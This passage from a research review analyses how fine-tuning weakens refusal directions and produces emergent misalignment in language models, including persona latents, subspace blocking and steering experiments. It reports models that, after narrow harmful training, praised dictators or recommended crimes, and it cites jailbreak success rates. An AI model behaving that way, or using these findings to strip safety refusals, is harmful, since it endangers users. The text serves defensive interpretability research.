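$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell} \big\| \mathbf{r}_\ell^\top h_\ell^{\text{new}} - \mathbf{r}_\ell^\top h_\ell^{\text{old}} \big\|_2$$

The table shows the share of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, that models did not refuse, according to a keyword test. The last column shows results for training with a strong penalty early on, followed by ordinary fine-tuning.

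| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | With early penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% |

The penalty also reduced the drift, and the models learned the reasoning task about as well as without it. This supports a causal role for the direction, although any penalty on changes to activations might help somewhat. Testing an equally strong penalty along other directions would show how much of the benefit is specific to the refusal direction.

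#### Rotation, weakening and noise

The cosine between the old and new directions can fall because the refusal signal got weaker, even if the signal still lies along the same axis. Suppose the original difference of means is $(3,1)$, where the first coordinate is refusal and the second is an incidental difference in topic between the two prompt sets. If training weakens the refusal part to 0.5 and leaves the topic part unchanged, the new vector is $(0.5,1)$, and its cosine with the old one is 0.71.

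The choice of prompts also adds noise. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured this noise by recomputing refusal directions on resampled prompts. The cosines stayed above 0.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some early and middle layers of post-trained Qwen3-8B. In those layers, a cosine of 0.75 between two checkpoints would be weak evidence of drift.

#### Moving activations or moving directions

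Refusal could fail because harmful prompts no longer activate the old directions, or because the directions that control refusal have changed. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured both in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Let the columns of $B_0$ span the original refusal cone and those of $B_t$ the cone re-estimated at checkpoint $t$, each with $k$ dimensions. The two measures are

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\|B_0^\top h\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad \text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*$$

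The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values, so the drift is 1 minus the average cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces.

During standard fine-tuning, alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and drift rose from 0 to 0.31, while the success rate of harmful prompts rose from 7% to 41%. Activations therefore moved out of the old subspace, and the subspace rotated. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri do not state which data produced these figures, and their main geometric analysis used ten harmful examples. They report only behaviour for fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, medical questions and general instructions, after which harmful prompts succeeded 33% to 40% of the time.

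The starting alignment of 0.91 is also suspiciously high. It means that a four-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream contained 83% of the activation's squared length. Refusal seems unlikely to account for so much of an activation. The subspace probably includes part of the large component that activations share, in which case both measures may partly reflect general changes in the model.

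#### A surviving signal

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves the refusal signal in place but changes what later layers do with it. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until no harmful test prompt succeeded, then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions. After that, harmful prompts succeeded 59.6% of the time. The logit lens showed that the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and higher.

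They also replaced the fine-tuned model's activation at the start of the reply with the safer model's activation. Doing this at the last layer restored 96.9% of the safer model's preference for refusal words. Only a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix follow the last layer, so the replacement almost guarantees the safer model's first-word scores. The result therefore doesn't show that the last layer caused the failure.

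Replacements in earlier layers had smaller effects. This is more useful evidence because it suggests that the fine-tuned later layers can turn even the safer model's activations toward compliance. But these layers also take input from the other token positions, which still held the fine-tuned model's activations.

Refusal was easy to restore. Training on ten safety examples brought the success rate of harmful prompts back to zero, and starting the reply with an apology reduced it from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. The first result is consistent with the model still being able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The apology result is weaker evidence for this, because a language model would tend to continue an apology with a refusal whatever the request.

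Fine-tuning can rotate or shrink the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests while the activations still separate the two kinds of request. It could also weaken refusal by shifting all activations equally toward compliant words, but that shift would cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other.

### What would settle the number

To separate the concept of refusal from its wording, one could vary the two independently by training copies of the same base model to refuse requests from one category of harm or many, with one opening phrase or many. If the number of directions grows with the number of categories even when every refusal begins with "I", the extra directions reflect what the model refuses. If it grows only with the number of opening phrases, they reflect the wording of the refusals. One should measure at the tokens of the request as well as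 just before the first word of the reply, and report the mean change separately from the variation around it.

Researchers could test whether two directions act on the same signal by weakening one and strengthening the other until the overall refusal rate returns to its original value. If the signal is shared, the model should refuse nearly the same prompts as before, and activations in later layers should largely return to their original values. If the directions act on separate signals, the model may refuse different prompts even though the overall rate is the same.

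To test whether refusal directions are stable, researchers need to extract them at each checkpoint from several independent sets of prompts, so that they can compare the drift between checkpoints with the variation between prompt sets. Testing each model's direction in the other would then show whether the old direction still controls refusal in the new model.

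## Does the direction cause the behaviour? Evidence from emergent misalignment

Developers train refusal deliberately, so a change in its direction could cause the new behaviour or be a side effect of learning new wording. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a model starts behaving in ways that its training data don't contain. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Other researchers later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports.

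Something in the model must connect flawed code with opinions about dictators, and a shared direction is an obvious candidate. It is fairly easy to test whether such a direction causes the behaviour or only accompanies it, because the original model almost never misbehaves this way and most of the harmful datasets have a harmless counterpart. Observing that a direction shifts during fine-tuning would not be enough to show that it causes the misbehaviour. Training on reckless advice also changes a model's tone and confidence, and a direction that tracks those could shift just as much without causing the misbehaviour.

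Most studies have a language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. An intervention that makes the model produce nonsense therefore also lowers the misalignment rate, so coherence matters as much as the rate. The rate also depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48.

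### Convergent directions and personas

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared models given different kinds of harmful training. To get a direction for each model, they subtracted its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned answers. Nadaf (2026) summarises the results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The directions from different models had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction at every layer cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating the same direction in two models with other training cut their misaligned answers by 90% and 78%. Adding the direction to the original chat model made it misaligned.

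The transfer between models is good evidence that the direction matters for misalignment in general, not just one topic. The high cosine similarities are weaker evidence. All the models started from the same checkpoint, and each direction comes from a contrast between two kinds of text, so the original model might produce a similar vector if given the same answers.

Soligo and colleagues also studied a model trained with a rank-one adapter, whose write vector had a cosine similarity of 0.04 with the misalignment direction. Removing the direction from the adapter's output lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The adapter had therefore mostly learned to write a different direction, which later layers converted into the one that controls the behaviour.

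In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated what such directions represent. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations from pretraining text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers in nine domains, ranked the latents by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, and steered with the top 1,000. Ten stood out because adding any of them to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

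The most effective latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and also on jailbreaks based on asking the model to play a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. They suggest a version of the reuse view, in which pretraining teaches the model many kinds of character and the bad ones are more likely to give bad advice. Strengthening a bad character lowers the training loss, but it also strengthens that character's other habits.

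A single character can't explain all their findings. Several of the ten latents represent sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did increase factual errors. No single latent produced the same mixture of bad behaviours as any fine-tuned model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found similar variety across 8 models and 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate behaved very differently.

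The toxic persona latent can also change when the behaviour does not. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training data were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only with 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see the early rise in activation as a possible warning of misalignment. The latent could cause misalignment only once its activation passes a threshold, but the same pattern could appear if it merely accompanies harmful training.

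Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) started from named traits instead of a dictionary. They computed a persona vector by subtracting a model's activations under a kind system prompt from those under an evil one. How far a model shifted along the vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait it later showed. Adding the vector to the activations strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. But models that shifted along the vector for one negative trait tended to shift along the others too, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these shifts matters.

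Persona vectors can also miss differences in misalignment. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on 12 false facts in two ways. One dataset contained instructions to assert the falsehood, and the other described a world in which it was true. The first caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet the original model's activations on the two datasets projected about equally onto eight persona vectors. The projections seemed to reflect that the data were false but not how much misalignment they would cause. Because the test did not use the trained models' activations, it is stronger evidence against the vectors as predictors of misalignment than as causes of it.

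### A subspace extracted before the harmful training

All the directions except the persona vectors came from comparisons that included a misaligned model. Nadaf instead extracted a subspace from the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before training any misaligned version of it, and kept that subspace unchanged afterwards.

The model answered questions about medicine, finance, sports and code under a neutral prompt. It then processed each answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Both passes used the same answer tokens, so the difference in activations could not come from the answer's wording. Nadaf averaged this difference over the answer's tokens, stacked the results from 12 questions and 24 layers for each domain, and kept the top four singular vectors.

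Nadaf compared the four domains with the same overlap measure that Ponkshe and colleagues used for safety subspaces. The average overlap was 0.513, or 657 times the value for random subspaces. As controls, Nadaf replaced the contrast between reckless and careful writers with contrasts between pairs of writing styles and pairs of topics.

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Multiple of chance |
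|---|---|---|
| Reckless or careful writer | 0.513 | 657 |
| Writing style | 0.801 | about 1,025 |
| Topic | 0.455 | about 580 |

The controls make the figure of 657 much less striking. Almost any consistent change to the system prompt seems to produce directions that overlap hundreds of times more than random directions do, and the persona prompts also shared a carrier sentence.

Nadaf merged the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each contrast. The persona subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with the style subspace and 0.097 with the topic subspace, so about 82% of it lies outside style. The overlap with style is still far above the chance level of 0.0016, so reckless writing apparently also differs somewhat in style.

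### Blocking and injecting the subspace

For the interventions, Nadaf extracted a subspace of up to four dimensions separately at layers 18, 24 and 30. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the blocking experiment removed it from every activation at those layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The injection experiment added the subspace's leading direction to the original, non-fine-tuned model at every token. The table gives the main results.

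| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without it | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace removed from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Subspace removed from a finished misaligned model | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Leading direction added to the original model | 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Subspace removed from weight gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% | |
| Only the subspace kept in weight gradients | 11.5% | 26.7% | |

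Stronger injections produced more misaligned answers. Adding a vector 15% as long as a typical activation gave 0.3% misaligned answers, 20% gave 5.6%, 25% gave 19.8% and 30% gave 45.4%. About 98% of the answers were still coherent at 30%, but fewer than 5% were at 50%. A constant shift along this direction is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, as the constant-shift view predicts.

Removing the subspace from a finished model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The model may also produce the behaviour by other routes, or later layers may rebuild what the intervention removes. Nadaf's data don't show which explanation is right.

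#### Activations and weights

The mathematics of adapted layers may explain why the weight-gradient result seems to contradict the blocking result. The gradient filter stopped the trained matrices from writing directly into the subspace, but they could still write in other directions that later layers could convert into the subspace, much as in Soligo and colleagues' rank-one model. Removing the subspace from the activations also removes anything that arrives by this indirect path. Measuring whether the gradient-filtered model's activations still shifted along the subspace would test this explanation. The comparison is also imperfect because the gradient experiments trained fewer matrices than the activation experiments.

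Editing the weights after training failed too. In one experiment, Nadaf removed the subspace from matrices that write to the residual stream, but injection still began to work at the same strength as before. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the region the edit was meant to clear, so other parts of the model must still have been writing there. These edits all used the same basis, and Nadaf evaluated them by measuring the probabilities of fixed answers instead of grading newly generated ones.

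Nadaf also argues that fine-tuning uses the subspace from its first step, because the first update on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, slightly more than the first update on the educational version did. But an update on harmless conversations raised it more than either. The calculation also doesn't involve the subspace, so it can't show that the first step used the subspace.

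#### How much the blocking result shows

The most serious problem is that blocking also removed the behaviour the model was supposed to learn. The model gave bad financial advice in 90% of the relevant test answers without blocking and in none with it. Blocking may have removed a specific disposition to be reckless, or it may have left the model unable to represent any bad character. Nadaf had a test for whether a model can still portray such a character but did not run it on this model.

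There may be a simpler explanation, because Nadaf switched the block off before testing. The model could have learned to give bad advice while the subspace was missing, then behaved well once its usual "careful writer" signal returned. Testing the model with the block still on would check this.

The random control matches the number of dimensions removed but not how much of the activations they carry. Delisle and Tan's results exposed the same weakness in other ablation studies. Removing four heavily used dimensions could prevent many kinds of learning, whatever those dimensions represent. However, the blocked model remained fluent, with an average coherence score of 96, compared with 86 for the unblocked model.

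All the results come from one 14-billion-parameter model that had already been instruction-tuned. The subspace existed before the harmful training, but Nadaf's experiments don't show whether it came from pretraining or chat training. Chat training is a real possibility because the subspace has an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction for behaving as an assistant. Making the subspace perpendicular to that direction did not weaken the block, so the overlap doesn't explain the result. Nadaf also cites Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), who extracted persona vectors from early pretraining checkpoints and used them to steer the finished chat model. The early vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones.

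### Different data, different directions

The convergence results came from fairly similar training data. In the medical, financial and sports datasets, people ask for help and receive bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested other formats in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial training had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code had a cosine of 0.46.

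They also ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.28%. Ablation only sets the component along a direction to zero, so the medical model probably had a component along the insecure-code direction that reduced misalignment. Ablating a random direction as a control would show how much of the rise is specific to this one. Either way, a direction that causes misalignment in one model need not do so in another model fine-tuned from the same weights.

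Li and colleagues also question the persona explanation. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each test prompt's activation was from the average activation on the training prompts. Prompts that were further away produced less misalignment after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

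This is good evidence against a persona that training switches on equally for every prompt. It is weaker evidence against a persona direction that becomes more active on prompts resembling the training data, because a prompt's distance from that data could determine how active the direction is, and the direction could still cause the misbehaviour. Measuring the direction's activation on each prompt and restoring it to its original value would help decide between these explanations.

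In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that both misalignment and its reversal depended on superficial features of the datasets. They also found that sudden changes in LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

### Large shifts and effective directions

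If the largest changes caused the behaviour, latents that shift more should also affect the behaviour more. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers from the same domain, then compared the two copies' SAE latents. The comparison removes most of the changes that any training on the domain would cause.

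Between 7% and 27% of the latents had a non-zero shift, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total shift. The percentages are a poor measure of how many concepts training changed, because almost any latent that is active on the test prompts will shift slightly. Even in the smallest dictionaries, 7% is about 9,000 latents. The concentration of the shift in a few latents is more informative, but most of the 200 latents that shifted most in each direction had no obvious connection to alignment, and many concerned the structure of prompts and conversations.

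Vetter and colleagues then chose about 30 latents per model whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or safety. About a fifth of these produced misalignment when used for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one latent for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen latents from the same lists had almost no effect. The size of a latent's shift did not predict how well it worked for steering, so the largest change did not reliably identify the cause, as with Nakamura's components in Llama.

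The latents that induced misalignment most strongly also did not reliably suppress it. The best inducing latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign models across all three training domains. If steering and training worked through the same mechanism, we would expect inducing and suppressing effects to match better.

Another reason for caution is that training a model on text that strongly activates a direction doesn't necessarily teach it to activate that direction more often. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the effective latents, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

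### Blocking directions during training

Intervening during training tests causation more directly than steering a finished model, because it shows what the model learns when a particular route is unavailable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used SAE latents for this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected latents that could induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one, then trained new copies with a penalty:

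$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \text{ReLU}(z_k^{\text{ft}} - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \text{ReLU}(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k^{\text{ft}})^2\Big]$$

$K^+$ contains the latents that harmful training strengthens, and $K^-$ contains those it weakens. The penalty applies only when a latent moves in the harmful direction, so training can still move it in the opposite direction.

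A strong penalty on one set of latents from financial advice reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six training domains. Performance on the narrow task, which was to give bad advice, fell by only about 4%. So it seems possible to separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one, though Nadaf's block did not do so. The penalty limited a few latents at one layer, while Nadaf removed whole dimensions at three layers.

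But the misalignment returned with longer training, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other latents or layers. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they penalised changes along a trait vector, and concluded that the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. So these latents seem to be the easiest route to misalignment, but not the only one. With Nadaf's complete removal, however, 0.02% of answers were misaligned even after a second pass over the data.

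Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tried both PCA and SAE directions. According to Nadaf's summary, they compared the original model with a finished misaligned one, had people interpret the candidate directions, and ablated the unwanted ones during a new training run. This greatly reduced misalignment. Ablating the leading principal components without interpreting them also removed the misalignment, but it destroyed performance on the intended task. The largest components evidently contained both what the researchers wanted the model to learn and what they didn't. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked just as well, so the method is mainly useful when the data can't be changed.

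The kind of intervention matters too. Nadaf describes experiments by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which ablating a persona direction during LoRA training cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction, and the model kept its coding skill. But in a 7-billion-parameter model with all weights trained, subtracting a persona vector during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. This increase comes from a single training run per condition, so its size is uncertain. They attribute it to training compensating for the subtraction. Chen and colleagues used the same effect by adding the harmful vector during training and removing it afterwards, so that training would shift the weights less towards producing it.

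### Why steering doesn't reveal the route that training used

Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but training may have changed the behaviour by moving activations along a different direction that those layers also respond to.

Steering along a direction can both induce and suppress misalignment even if harmful training didn't shift activations along that direction. Suppose that later layers add two coordinates and produce a misaligned answer if the sum exceeds 1. The original model's activation is $(0,0)$, so adding $(2,0)$ makes the model misaligned. Harmful training instead adds $(0,2)$, which also makes the model misaligned. Subtracting $(2,0)$ from the trained model's activation gives $(-2,2)$, which sums to 0, so the model behaves well again.

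The steering results in real models have this weakness to varying degrees. Wang and colleagues also showed that their latents became more active after training, which rules out the extreme case in the example, but the increase could be too small to cause the behaviour. Steering often makes much larger changes than training does, and the 62% in Gemma 3 suggests that it can go well beyond the effect of training.

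A better test uses the change that training actually made, and it has two parts. The first, restoring, is the replacement that Minder and colleagues used on narrowly trained models, applied to the direction under study. If misalignment falls to its original level, the trained model needed that change. The second, inserting, adds only that change to the original model:

$$h_{\text{insert}} = h_{\text{base}} + P(h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

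where $P$ projects onto the direction. If the original model becomes about as misaligned as the trained one, a change of that size is enough. In the two-coordinate example, both tests correctly find no effect for the first coordinate.

The two tests can give different results. Insertion would fail if training had also changed how later layers use the direction, as seems to have happened with the backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Restoring at a single layer could fail if later layers recreate the difference, so researchers should also try restoring at several layers at once. Both tests need the controls already described for the largest component.

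Even a clear result would only describe how the finished model works. To test whether training depended on the direction, one would hold the projection onto it at the original model's value throughout training, then test the model with and without this constraint. Training well past the usual stopping point would show whether misalignment returns through a different mechanism.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran a test on attention heads that was close to the restoring test. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and found the five heads in each copy that moved activations furthest toward that copy's misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in all copies. They then replaced these heads' outputs with those of the original model on the same text while each trained model wrote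 its answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall. Because the replacement undoes a change that training made, it is better evidence than steering is about how training produced the behaviour, although it rests on only nine prompts. It also replaces the heads' entire output, including parts unrelated to the misalignment direction. Replacing only the part of their output along that direction would show whether the heads affect behaviour through it.
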